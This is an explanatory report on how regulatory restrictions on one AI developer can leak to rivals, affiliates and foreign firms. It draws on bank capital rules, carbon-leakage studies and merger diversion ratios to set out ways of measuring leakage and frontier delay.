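# How restrictions on one AI developer leak to rivals, subsidiaries and other countries

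## What a restriction on one AI developer is, and what leakage from it means

A firm-level restriction is a limit on one company. In artificial intelligence (AI), a government may forbid a developer to train a larger model or sell the one it has, or a developer may set such a limit for itself. An industry-wide rule is different because it binds every competitor at once. When only one developer has to stop, its customers still want the product, its engineers can take jobs elsewhere and its rivals carry on. Some of the restricted activity may then reappear where the restriction does not apply. Bank regulators call this leakage, and economists have measured it in banking for years.

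The United States tried restricting individual AI companies in 2026. Mark Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, recounts that after Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the Washington think tank Third Way, objects that the government responded very differently to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, even though its capabilities were similar to Fable 5's. If Third Way is right about the similarity, customers who lost Fable 5 could get a close substitute from a company the order did not cover.

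### How US bank rules tighten on a single firm

The graduated version of such a restriction comes from US banking, where a system called prompt corrective action automatically tightens limits on a bank as its capital falls. Capital is roughly the owners' own money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors or the public fund that insures them lose anything. Congress created the system in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991. That law is the basis for *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), a rule of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

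Regulators sort each bank into one of five categories by comparing its capital with its assets. The thresholds below come from *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The table leaves out two other capital ratios, and a bank counts as undercapitalized if it falls short on any one ratio.

| Category | Total capital against risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio | What changes for the bank |
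|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | No payouts that would leave it undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on some brokered deposits and on deposit rates |
| Undercapitalized | Under 8% | Under 4% | No capital payouts, a recovery plan within 45 days, limits on asset growth, and no acquisitions, branches or new lines of business without approval |
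| Significantly undercapitalized | Under 6% | Under 3% | Limits on executive pay, plus measures such as forced recapitalization, limits on dealings with affiliates, or an order to shrink |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | No separate test | Approval for any material transaction outside the usual course of business; closure or sale normally follows |

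Regulators have little choice about starting this process, because the statute, available on the US government's publication site govinfo, states that the banking agencies "shall" take prompt corrective action. The rule covers every insured bank, but its restrictions apply to one bank at a time. A bank with a total capital ratio of 7.9% can no longer expand freely, while a nearby competitor at 11% can open a new branch and take its borrowers.

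Some of the rules cover a bank's affiliates, meaning its parent, its subsidiaries and companies with the same owner. Any company that controls an undercapitalized bank has to guarantee the bank's recovery plan, and if the bank's capital falls further, the FDIC may restrict the bank's transactions with its affiliates. These provisions mainly protect the bank's remaining money, though they also narrow one route by which business could leave it. Nothing in the system stops a healthy competitor from taking the bank's business.

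### A similar ladder for AI developers

Several proposals apply the graduated approach to AI, mostly by borrowing from other parts of bank regulation. Pranav Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) starts from Basel III, the international bank-capital standards that followed the 2008 crisis. It proposes a rule, known to developers in advance, under which faster growth in capability triggers stronger safeguards, with the trigger based on three measurements.

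The main one, "effective compute-at-risk", estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective amount of computing used to train the model. A runs from 0 to 1 and compares the model's autonomy with that of the most autonomous system in the sector. R, on the same scale, compares its reach with that of the most widely deployed model. A powerful model that nobody can use outside a sealed test environment therefore scores low, although Mehta sets a floor on R so that it never counts as harmless. He also counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving more weight to independent testers and those with deeper access, and scores how consistently the model behaves safely under attack. A high ECAR, too little testing or inconsistent safety behavior would lead to network isolation, fewer tools for the model, compulsory audits and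 limits on the speed of deployment. The scheme covers models that developers use internally and would begin as a voluntary pilot.

Under this ladder, an AI developer would face tighter limits as its models grow stronger, whereas a bank faces them as it weakens. The leading companies would face the heaviest controls, while those just behind them, which are the most likely to pick up displaced work, would face lighter ones. Mehta partly addresses this with a sector-wide buffer that tightens for all the leading developers when capability rises sharply across the industry. He also concedes that capability is much harder to verify than capital, because auditors have no accounting identity to check.

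Other authors leave more to judgment. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, wants officials with access to a developer's documents and staff, who could begin with informal guidance and move up to delayed launches, required changes and, in extreme cases, a revoked license. Thomas would have an industry body under government supervision impose the lighter sanctions, such as extra testing for a borderline model, and leave suspensions and large fines to the government. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) supplies a reason for making the company the unit of regulation at all: it argues that a statute on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. (A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of its time.)

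A ladder of this kind could use four restrictions:

- A ban on new training runs keeps a developer from building its next model, and ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let senior federal officials order one in an emergency.
- A ban on new releases lets the developer build a model but not sell it, a power that Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wants the government to hold over models that fail safety tests, although he runs Anthropic himself.
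- Narrower access keeps a model in service but limits who may use it, how often, with which features or for what purpose, all of which *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists as corrections a developer can make after release.
- A cap on growth holds down how fast a developer adds users or computing capacity, much as the bank rule holds down asset growth.

### What a developer needs in order to operate

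A restriction stops one company from using certain resources for a certain purpose, but the resources still exist, and other people or organizations own most of them.

Compute, meaning the chips and data-center capacity that train and run models, is scarce in most of the world. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), only a few countries have the computing infrastructure, energy supply and technical talent to develop frontier systems. That concentration limits where work displaced by a restriction can go. It also makes any capacity a restricted developer gives up valuable to the few companies able to use it.

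Staff are nearly as scarce, and an order to a company does not bind an engineer who resigns from it. Thomas uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for the cost of a high-quality AI engineer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats human expertise as a separate control point that researchers have paid less attention to than compute and security.

Know-how covers the methods for training a model and the trained parameters. Departing staff remember some of it, and some is already public. If a developer has released an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters are published so that anyone with enough hardware can run it, an order to that developer cannot recall the copies.

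AI developers need capital before they earn most of their revenue. ARI's blueprint illustrates the scale, as it would cover only developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations on a single model. Investors can put their next round of funding into a rival instead. Customers need a model that does the job more than they need one from a particular company.

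Mehta lists shared cloud providers, shared model architectures and staff moves among the channels that could spread risk from one laboratory to another. Work displaced by a restriction could move through the same channels.

### Leakage, intended effects and evasion

Restricted activity can leak to rivals, affiliates and other countries. These categories overlap, since a subsidiary abroad is both an affiliate and a foreign firm. Suppose a regulator bans a developer from selling a model because its safeguards don't stop users from getting help with computer break-ins. Customers may buy a rival's model with equally weak safeguards. A sister company with a license to the same model may keep selling it if the order names only the developer. A company in another country may also build and sell what the developer cannot. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI regulation, raises this last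 possibility for the UK, whose limited market size could expose it to "regulatory flight".

"Another country" here means another regulator's legal jurisdiction, which can include firms operating in the same country. The NBER's *The Challenge of Macro-Prudential Regulation* (2012) summarizes work by Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek on Britain, where capital rules applied to UK-regulated banks but not to the local branches of foreign banks. When the regulated banks lent less, those branches lent more, offsetting nearly a third of the reduction.

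Some movement of activity away from a restricted developer is intended. If the customers in the example switch to a rival whose safeguards hold, the regulator has what it wanted, because it objected to unsafe access, which has not reappeared. Banking also shows that whether movement undermines a restriction depends on the restriction's aim. According to the FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2019), an earlier manual on applications, the system exists to resolve banks' problems at the least long-term loss to the deposit insurance fund. A depositor who leaves a failing bank for a sound one helps with that. Under Basel III, regulators can also raise capital requirements to slow lending as a whole, and a borrower who then finds the same loan at another bank works against that aim. Anyone measuring leakage therefore has to state what the restriction was for. The leakage rate, which divides the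 rise in activity outside a restriction by the fall inside it, cannot show whether the new supplier is safer than the old one.

Evasion is different because somebody breaks the order. The developer in the example would evade it by secretly selling the forbidden model under another name. *The Open-Weight Paradox* quotes a list from earlier work of ways around controls on computing power, which mixes evasion with lawful workarounds: chip smuggling, the use of chips that the controls do not cover, and access to computing through the cloud. Smuggling is a crime, buying an uncontrolled chip is legal, and whether renting capacity breaks a rule depends on how the rule defines access. Most leakage is lawful, since the rival, the engineer and the customer have no order to obey. Better enforcement can reduce evasion, but it does not stop a lawful sale by a company outside the rule. Stopping that sale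 requires a wider rule or an agreement with whoever regulates the company.

A few cases are borderline. Thomas would let the supervisor extend the restriction, case by case, to new companies "plainly structured to evade the rules". Such a company might break no law as written, even though its founders set it up solely to avoid the restriction.

### Two positions on restricting one firm

Some argue that restricting a single firm only shifts the work to others. The more familiar version of this argument is about countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, and the related claim that researchers and investors will follow. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the argument to companies. It argues that competition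 is preventing safety and cites Anthropic's decision to abandon its own safety guarantee for new releases.

In OpenAI's warning, this premise supports lighter rules, while in the forum post it supports binding rules on every developer at once. The premise holds only if rivals can do the same work, have the chips and staff to take it on, and face no comparable limits. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes the last condition for China, where people most often assume it holds, and calls the supposed "wild west" of Chinese AI development largely a myth.

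The other position is that even a partial or temporary effect is worth having. Mehta expects his scheme to work best with broad adoption but says "it is not worthless at partial adoption". He lists regulatory havens and work that goes underground among its likely failures. Wills suggests that delay is useful in itself because supervisors could stage the release of a new capability, giving safety-critical institutions time to adapt before it becomes widely available. ARI designs its emergency power so that an order lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it.

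The effect of a restriction depends on how much work leaks, where it goes and how long it takes to get there. If half of a developer's restricted work moves to a company whose safeguards fail three times as often, total failures rise by half, so the restriction has made things worse even though the other half of the work stopped. If all the work moves to equally careful rivals but takes six months to reappear, the restriction has still given hospitals, banks and software vendors six months to prepare. That delay helps a good deal if they use it to patch their systems, but very little otherwise.

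## How leakage is measured

As a formula, the leakage rate is:

L = (rise in activity outside the restriction) / (fall in activity inside it)

If a restricted firm's activity falls by 100 units and other firms' activity rises by 33 as a result, the leakage rate, L, is 33% and the net cut is 67 units. When L is zero, none of the cut is offset, and when L is 100%, the restriction has moved the activity without reducing the total. L is negative if other firms' activity also falls, and above 100% if their activity rises by more than the restricted firm's falls.

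### Carbon emissions and bank credit

When one country makes its factories pay for the carbon dioxide they emit, some production may move to a country that does not. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel that reviews climate research, defined carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act to cut them, divided by the reduction inside those countries. The IPCC cites an early estimate by Paltsev (2001), who modeled the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that limited the emissions of industrialized countries. He put leakage at 10.5%, or between 5% and 15% depending on assumptions such as how easily capital moves between countries.

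Estimates from later models vary much more. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) covers 25 modelling studies of schemes in which a government caps total emissions and lets companies trade permits. Their estimates range from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of 27.27%. A negative rate can arise when cleaner technology developed under the cap spreads to companies outside it.

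Some of that range reflects differences between the schemes. The estimated rate falls by about 4.7 percentage points for each additional tenth of the world's emissions that a scheme covers, and one study in the review put leakage through lost competitiveness at 28% if the European Union acts alone but 3% if China joins. The choice of model also matters, since models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than narrower models. In studies of what companies did after schemes began, Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on international trade, although investment did shift away from regulated places. A leakage rate therefore depends on the rule and on which firms it leaves out, so the carbon average can't simply be applied to AI.

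In banking, *Regulatory arbitrage in action*, a Bank of England paper, points to leakage through nonbank lenders, which bank regulation doesn't cover, and through the foreign branches of international banks. The British figure of nearly a third is an estimate of L for these branches, calculated in several steps.

Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, used data from 1998 to 2007, when the UK's Financial Services Authority set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank, ranging from 8% to 23%. Their sample had 104 banks that were subject to these rules and 173 branches of foreign banks that were not. For each branch, they built a reference group from regulated banks' lending to the same parts of the economy, so a branch that lent mainly to property companies was compared mainly with regulated banks' property lending. They estimated how the branch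 responded when higher capital requirements reduced lending in its reference group.

For every 1% cut in the reference group's lending growth, branch lending growth rose by 3.0%. That sounds like three times the original cut, but the branches were small. An average branch lent £630 million a quarter and an average regulated bank £9.5 billion, although there were more branches than regulated banks. Adjusting for both size and number gives:

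3.0 × (63/950) × (173/104) ≈ 0.33

The paper's estimate is 32.9%, which it describes as a likely lower bound because borrowers could also have gone to lenders abroad or raised money in the capital markets. It warns against treating the figure as definitive for other countries or for Britain's future.

### Weighting leakage by risk

AI has no unit equivalent to the ton of carbon dioxide, which climate economists can add up because it does the same damage to the climate wherever it is emitted. An analyst could measure AI leakage in users, revenue, training compute or tokens (the small pieces of text by which providers bill usage), and each choice can produce a different leakage rate. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) lists prices of $3 per million tokens for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $1.25 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a customer moved 100 million tokens from the Anthropic model to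 the Google one, Anthropic would lose $300 and Google would gain $125, so leakage would be 100% in tokens but about 42% in revenue.

Neither figure measures harm. To do that, let r be the risk per unit of activity where it lands, compared with the risk per unit where it used to be. Each unit that disappears from the restricted firm removes one unit of risk, and L × r units come back elsewhere. Total risk rises when

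L × r > 1

At L = 33%, the break-even value of r is about 3. If the 33 units move to a rival three times as risky, they add back 99 of the 100 units of risk that the restriction removed. At r = 4 they add back 132, so the restriction increases total risk. In the earlier example of a company whose safeguards fail three times as often, L was 0.5 and r was 3, so L × r was 1.5.

If the destination is safer, the volume figure understates how much the restriction reduces risk. With r = 0.5, the same 33 units carry 16.5 units of risk, so total risk falls by 83.5 rather than 67. Even with 100% leakage, the restriction would cut risk in half.

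The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative caps power-plant emissions in a group of northeastern US states. Chen and colleagues describe how power companies there imported more electricity from outside, mainly from nearby gas plants. Because gas emits less carbon than coal, the shift could reduce emissions even though generation had leaked. But Daubanes and colleagues, who put leakage at 42% in a 2021 study, warned that the switch from coal to gas had come with higher US coal exports and more gas production worldwide, which could push total leakage above 100%.

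For AI, r is hard to estimate because it depends on the risk of the activity that moves, which a rival's average safety record may not reflect. If an order stops a developer from serving people who want help breaking into computers, those people are likely to look for whichever alternative refuses them least often. The formula also assumes that risk is proportional to volume. If a single user with access to a dangerous capability can do the damage, cutting the number of users by two-thirds may reduce the danger by far less than two-thirds.

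### The diversion ratio

The leakage rate treats everyone outside the restriction as one group, but r differs from firm to firm, so it also matters which firm gains. Competition regulators ask a similar question about mergers. The Department of Justice's *Evaluating Competition Among Firms*, part of the US merger guidelines, defines the diversion ratio from one product to another as the fraction of unit sales lost by the first, after a change in its terms such as a price increase, that would go to the second. The ratio from one product to a group of rival products is the aggregate diversion ratio, or recapture rate.

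Suppose a restricted developer loses 100 units of sales. Rival A picks up 40, rival B picks up 20, open-weight models pick up 15, and the customers behind the other 25 stop using AI for the task. The diversion ratios are 40%, 20% and 15%, and the aggregate is 75%. If the risk per unit is 1 at the restricted developer, 2 at A, 0.5 at B and 3 for the open-weight models, the diverted sales carry 80 + 10 + 45 = 135 units of risk, 35% more than the original 100 sales did. If A and B swapped shares, the aggregate diversion ratio would still be 75%, but the diverted sales would carry 105 units of risk, an increase of 5%.

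ten Kate and Niels (2014), in *The Diversion Story*, point out that people have used the term in two ways. Some mean the fraction of customers leaving product A who switch to product B, while others mean B's extra sales as a fraction of A's lost sales. The two differ whenever a customer buys a different amount after switching. If 100 customers who each bought 10 units leave, and 40 of them go to B and buy 15 units each, the customer version gives 40% and the sales version gives 60%. An AI customer who finds that a replacement model needs more attempts to finish a job would widen the gap in the same way.

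The diversion ratio for sales has the same form as the leakage rate but counts only customers who left the restricted firm. Leakage includes every increase the restriction causes elsewhere, even if no customer moved. For instance, a rival might rent the restricted developer's unused chips and use them to serve people who had never bought an AI service.

To estimate diversion, the Department of Justice looks at how customers reacted to past price changes, at companies' records of contracts won and lost, and at surveys. *The Role of Diversion Ratios and Surveys in Horizontal Mergers* explains that analysts can combine surveys with aggregate sales data. Much of this evidence concerns price increases, though, and customers may choose different alternatives when an order takes a model off the market. A small price rise drives away the customers who were closest to leaving, while a ban displaces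 everyone, including people with a strong reason to prefer that model.

Studies of products that disappear from sale come closer. *Product removal*, by Mummalaneni and Zhang, analyzed roughly 50,000 cases in which a grocery store stopped carrying a particular peanut butter, and found that diversion ratios varied significantly. The paper examines how a removal affects the brand that owned the product, since some shoppers switch to another jar from the same company. AI customers may do the same. Fradkin found that usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell when Anthropic released its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no obvious change in usage of the competing models he tracked. If customers are equally willing to move back, an order that withdraws only a developer's newest model might send many of them to its previous one, which would not be leakage.

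### Measuring delay at the frontier

Sales and loans can usefully be totaled across firms, but frontier capability, meaning what the most advanced model can do, cannot. When a dangerous capability first exists depends only on the first developer to reach it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, accordingly defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability.

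Suppose the leading developer stops for p months, and an equally fast rival is g months behind. A step that the leader would have taken in d months now takes it d + p months. The rival needs d + g months. Whoever arrives sooner sets the new date, so the frontier slips by the smaller of the two delays:

slip = min(p, g)

If the leading developer pauses for six months and its closest rival is three months behind, the frontier is delayed by only three months. Half of the intended delay is lost even if the rival hires nobody and buys no extra chips, in which case the leakage rate measured in compute is zero. Measures of volume can also overstate the effect of leakage. If all of the leader's customers moved to a company with older models, leakage in sales would be 100%, but the move would not advance the frontier.

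A rival may also speed up when the leader stops, because it gains staff, chips and revenue. Call its new speed s, where s = 1 means the leader's normal pace. The rival has g + d months of work ahead of it at that pace, so it now arrives after

(g + d) / s months

The table shows how this affects a six-month pause (p = 6) when the rival starts three months behind (g = 3) and the leader was six months from the next step (d = 6). The numbers are illustrative and do not describe real companies.

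| Rival's speed (s) | Rival arrives after | Frontier slips by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 9 months | 3 months |
| 1.2 | 7.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 0 months |
| 2 | 4.5 months | None: the step comes 1.5 months early |

A 20% increase in the rival's speed halves the delay. The delay disappears when s reaches 1 + g/d, so the increase required is smaller for more distant steps. For a step 12 months away, a rival working at 1.25 times the leader's pace would eliminate the delay if it could sustain that pace for a year.

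Of the calculation's assumptions, the gap g is probably the easiest to defend, at least roughly. In the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the Anthropic chief executive's view that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If there is more than one rival, the relevant one is whichever would arrive first, which might be a faster company that starts further back.

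The length of the pause, p, is uncertain because it should count only the time in which the leader makes no progress. AI Futures Project notes that even if a government forced companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, they might generate training data for later use, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. A voluntary pause may also coincide with a developer's normal schedule. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic's six-week delay came when it would have turned to later stages of training anyway.

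The weakest assumption is the constant speed s. A rival cannot use new engineers or chips on the first day, and it might lose some of them when the leader resumes. If the rival in the 1.2 row dropped back to normal speed after six months, it would arrive after 7.8 months instead of 7.5. A bigger problem is that s may be below 1, because followers learn from leaders, partly by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). AI Futures Project puts Chinese developers four to eight months behind American ones and estimates that they would take about a year to catch up if the Americans halted. This implies that they would move at one-third to two-thirds of their former pace. In the table, a rival at 0.75 cannot overtake the leader, and the frontier slips by the full six months.

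The same pause might speed up a domestic competitor that hires the leader's engineers and slow down one that depends on copying the leader's models, so predicting the delay requires a separate s for each rival.

### Separating leakage from ordinary growth

All of these measures depend on the change that a restriction caused, but an observer can see only the change that happened after it, which may be quite different. Economists call this the identification problem.

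Suppose a restricted developer's usage drops from 400 units to 300 in the three months after an order, while a rival's rises from 200 to 260. A before-and-after comparison gives an L of 60%. But if both would have grown by 10% without the order, the restricted developer would have reached 440 and the rival 220. The order then reduced the restricted developer's usage by 140 units and raised the rival's by 40, so L is 29%. This mistake is easy to make when usage is growing fast. Fradkin found that total usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models, rose from around 50 billion tokens a day to over 250 billion between January and April 2025.

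If the rival released a better or cheaper model in the same weeks as the order, some of its 40 units came from the launch. Some of the restricted developer's losses may have come from the launch too, since those customers would have left for the new model anyway. Nobody can separate the effects of the order and the launch using only the two companies' totals.

Launch effects can be large. Fradkin found that after Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, the model's usage quickly overtook that of every model he compared it with. None of those models lost usage at the same time, which he reads as a sign that the launch greatly expanded the market. If a regulator had restricted one of Google's competitors that month, a simple calculation would have counted much of Google's gain as leakage. Fradkin notes that his method, which tracks usage before and after each launch, requires that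 nothing else of similar importance happened in the same period and that the launch itself did not bring people to OpenRouter or drive them away. A large app joining the platform in the same weeks would spoil the comparison.

Carbon researchers face the same difficulty. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* notes that production can shift for reasons unrelated to policy, such as growing demand in another region. In the northeastern US case, Zhou and Huang (2021) tried to work out how much of the growth in gas's share of power generation was due to the emissions cap and how much to other causes. According to Chen and colleagues, falling gas prices elsewhere accounted for more of the growth (5.17%) than the cap did (2.98%).

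Regulators rarely choose which developer to restrict at random, so the reason for the restriction can also distort the estimate. If an order follows a security breach, some customers would have left because of the breach even without the order. Counting them would overstate both the fall the order caused at the restricted developer and the rise it caused elsewhere.

Aiyar and colleagues had a partial answer to this in Britain, where the Financial Services Authority set capital requirements mainly by looking at a bank's organization, systems and reporting, so the requirements were unlikely to be a reaction to how fast the bank was lending. They also checked whether banks with worsening loans faced higher requirements, and found that changes in write-offs, the loans a bank gives up on collecting, did not predict changes in the requirement. They then used the changes in capital requirements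 as an instrument, counting only the part of the fall in regulated lending that those changes could explain. This method works if the requirements affected foreign branches only through the regulated banks' lending, and they found it hard to imagine another route.

That design needed 104 regulated banks and nearly a decade of separate decisions. AI has only a handful of frontier developers and very few orders against any of them, so a similar statistical test isn't yet possible. The next best evidence would be records of which customers left a restricted developer and where they went, but many customers never leave outright. Fradkin found that popular coding and chat apps used several companies' models at once. When such an app loses access to one model, it can send the same work to another it already uses, and the switch may appear only as a change in how much the app uses each model.

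The same problem affects the pause calculation, where s should capture only the extra speed a rival gains because the leader stopped. A rival that moves faster during the pause might have done so anyway, since development was already speeding up. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, the evaluation nonprofit METR estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI.

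## What happened when regulators restricted individual banks

Between 1998 and 2007, Britain's regulator tightened the rules on one bank at a time, which is the closest banking has come to a controlled test of firm-level restriction. The estimate that leakage offset about a third of the cut in lending comes from this period. The British studies also show which lenders took over the lost business and which did not, and that pattern is at least as useful for AI as the estimate.

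### A separate capital rule for each bank

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) called each bank's minimum capital ratio its "trigger ratio" and would intervene if the bank fell below it. The FSA announced each change to the ratio in a formal letter to the bank's board, and the public never saw the number. Aiyar and colleagues counted 132 changes over the nine years. Most banks had one or none, and 35 had two or more.

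A bank can meet a higher capital requirement by raising capital or by lending less. Raising capital usually means selling new shares, and investors tend to take that as a sign managers think the shares are overpriced. British banks mostly chose to lend less. When a bank's requirement rose by one percentage point, its lending growth fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points over four quarters, and the paper found no significant change in the amount of capital banks held. These figures cover loans to businesses outside finance, not mortgages or other household lending.

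Lending can also fall because borrowers want fewer loans. To account for this, the paper tracked employment growth in 14 sectors and weighted each sector by its share of the bank's loans. A slump in construction would therefore count heavily for a bank that lent mainly to builders.

When regulators demanded more capital, banks that usually held well above their minimum seem to have cut lending more than banks that held little extra. Aiyar and colleagues suggest that banks hold a lot of extra capital because they find it hard to raise money, so a new requirement affects them more.

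### Why foreign branches escaped the rule

A foreign bank could operate in Britain through a subsidiary or a branch. A subsidiary is a separate British company with its own capital, so the FSA set its capital requirement just as it did for a British-owned bank. Of the 104 regulated banks in the study, 56 were foreign subsidiaries. A branch is legally part of its foreign parent and has no separate capital, so the parent's home regulator supervised it. Most home regulators required a uniform 8%, while British requirements averaged about 11%. A foreign subsidiary and a foreign branch could therefore lend to the same company under different rules. In four sectors, branches supplied 40% or more of the lending.

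The researchers knew how much each bank lent to each sector but not the names of the borrowers, so they calculated the growth of each branch's reference group, the regulated lending it competed with, from those sector figures:

reference lending growth = sum over all sectors of (sector's share of the branch's loans in the previous quarter × growth in regulated banks' lending to that sector)

For example, a branch might make 70% of its loans to property companies and 30% to manufacturers. If regulated banks' lending falls by 4% in property and grows by 1% in manufacturing, the reference group's lending growth is 0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × 1 = −2.5%.

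The paper constructed the reference group's capital requirement in a similar way. Suppose one bank makes a fifth of all regulated property loans and lends nothing to manufacturers, and its requirement rises by one point. The requirement for the property sector then rises by 0.2 points, and the requirement for this branch's reference group by 0.14. A change in one bank's requirement therefore affected the figure for a branch's reference group only to the extent that the bank and the branch lent to the same kinds of company.

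Across six versions of the calculation by Aiyar and colleagues, a 1% cut in the reference group's lending growth raised the branch's lending growth by 2.7% to 3.3%. Adjusted for the size and number of branches, that range corresponds to leakage of 30% to 36%. Some versions also accounted for capital rules in the branch's home country, in case those had changed at the same time, and the estimate barely moved.

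Regulated banks don't seem to have replaced each other's lending. In preliminary tests, reported only in a footnote, a regulated bank's lending did not change significantly when another bank's requirement rose. The paper's explanation is that branches, which had lower requirements, could take on the extra business more cheaply than any British-regulated bank could. A null result from an unpublished test is weak evidence, and small gains spread over many banks would be hard to detect. Still, it suggests that the lending moved mainly to firms under lighter rules, even though the restricted banks had plenty of other competitors.

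### Loans moved within a group and loans won by competitors

Some foreign banks ran both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain. If the FSA raised the subsidiary's capital requirement, the group could record new loans at the branch instead. Aiyar, Calomiris and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied*, tried to distinguish this kind of transfer from ordinary competition. They traced the parent of every foreign branch and subsidiary by hand and found 21 branches with a sister subsidiary in Britain.

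When a subsidiary's requirement rose by one point, lending growth at its sister branch rose by about 35 percentage points over a year. The increase is so large partly because the branches were small, lending £1.2 billion on average against £8.8 billion for the subsidiaries. Branches that were smaller relative to the subsidiary grew more in percentage terms.

A sister branch had several advantages over an outside lender. It could keep a customer the group already knew, and moving a loan between the group's books cost little. It probably also heard about the new requirement weeks or months in advance, while outside lenders never saw the number.

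The paper then estimated what would happen if every regulated bank's requirement rose by one point. Regulated banks would lend about £60.6 billion less, and the branches would replace part of that:

| Who lends more, and why | Branches | Average loans per branch | Extra lending per branch | Share of the cut replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branches with no sister subsidiary, competing for business | 96 | £582 million | £140 million | 22.1% |
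| Branches taking over loans from their own group | 21 | £1,164 million | £373 million | 12.9% |
| The same 21 branches, competing with other banks | 21 | £1,164 million | £233 million | 8.1% |

Total leakage comes to 43.1%, higher than the first paper's figure because this calculation treats the two kinds of branch separately. Competition accounts for 70% of it. That split is approximate because, to compare the two routes, the paper rescaled its measure of competitors' requirements and applied the result to a full one-point rise. The paper concludes that a rule forcing each foreign bank to choose between a branch and a subsidiary would not solve the problem, since most of the lending moved between unrelated companies.

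When capital requirements rise for every bank at once, transfers within banking groups look minor, because only 16 of the 89 regulated banks in this sample had a sister branch. The effect could be much larger for a single restricted bank that did have one. On the paper's averages, such a subsidiary would cut its lending by about £500 million after a one-point rise (5.7% of £8.8 billion), and its sister branch would add about £370 million. That replaces about three-quarters of the lost lending, not counting any new loans from competitors. This is only a rough guide, because it combines averages from banks of very different sizes, but it suggests that the average leakage rate badly understates leakage when the restricted firm has an affiliate outside the rule.

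The shift in lending may also be hard to reverse. When the researchers separated increases from decreases, a one-point increase in the requirement raised the sister branch's lending growth by 57 percentage points or more, but a reduction produced no matching fall. Raising a requirement and later lowering it could therefore leave the loans at the branch permanently. The researchers warn that the difference between increases and decreases is not robust when they divide their small sample further.

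Aiyar and colleagues found no sign that borrowers sold bonds or shares to investors instead of borrowing from a bank. Bank loans come with detailed terms and depend on private knowledge of the borrower, which bond investors lack. The finding holds for ordinary years, but bonds can become an important substitute when other banks are also in trouble. After the financial crisis, when nearly all banks were under pressure at once, British companies issued more bonds each year from 2009 to 2012 than they had on average from 2003 to 2008.

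Two economists commented on the paper when it came out, and neither fully accepted its policy conclusions. Isabel Schnabel pointed to the end of 2003, when British requirements rose sharply on average. If branches were filling the gap, foreign lending should have held up better than domestic lending, but it shrank while domestic lending kept growing. She admitted that this comparison controls for nothing else. She also doubted that changes made bank by bank can predict the effect of a rule that tightens for everyone, because unaffected banks readily take business from affected ones. This second objection is reasonable if the goal is to control credit across a whole economy, but it matters much less for restrictions on a single firm, because the British changes were also made one firm at a time.

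Ester Faia objected to treating substitution as a failure. She argued that if supervisors find and fix the institutions that could bring down others, it is a good sign that borrowers can still get credit elsewhere.

### Rules on the lender and rules on the loan

In *Regulatory arbitrage in action*, Dennis Reinhardt and Rhiannon Sowerbutts looked for the same effect across 37 countries from 2005 to 2014. They measured how fast companies and households borrowed from foreign banks after regulators at home tightened one of three kinds of rule. These rules were national and covered many banks at once.

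After a typical tightening of capital rules, borrowing from foreign banks grew 1.3 percentage points a quarter faster over the next two quarters. It did not speed up after regulators tightened lending standards, for example by limiting the size of a mortgage relative to the home's value. Results for reserve requirements, which force banks to hold back part of their deposits, suggested some leakage but did not hold up in the paper's checks.

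The paper attributes the difference to what each rule covers. A capital rule applies to the lender, so a foreign branch escapes it. A limit on mortgage size applies to the loan, so it usually binds every bank offering mortgages in the country, and a stricter limit gives foreign banks no advantage. The paper also found no leakage from capital rules in countries where foreign banks operated mainly through subsidiaries, which the rules cover. If the leakage had occurred because foreign banks could raise money more easily than local ones, it should have appeared there too.

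The study doesn't measure how much the restricted banks cut back, so the 1.3 points are not a leakage rate. It also records each policy change only as yes or no, so a mild rule counts the same as a severe one.

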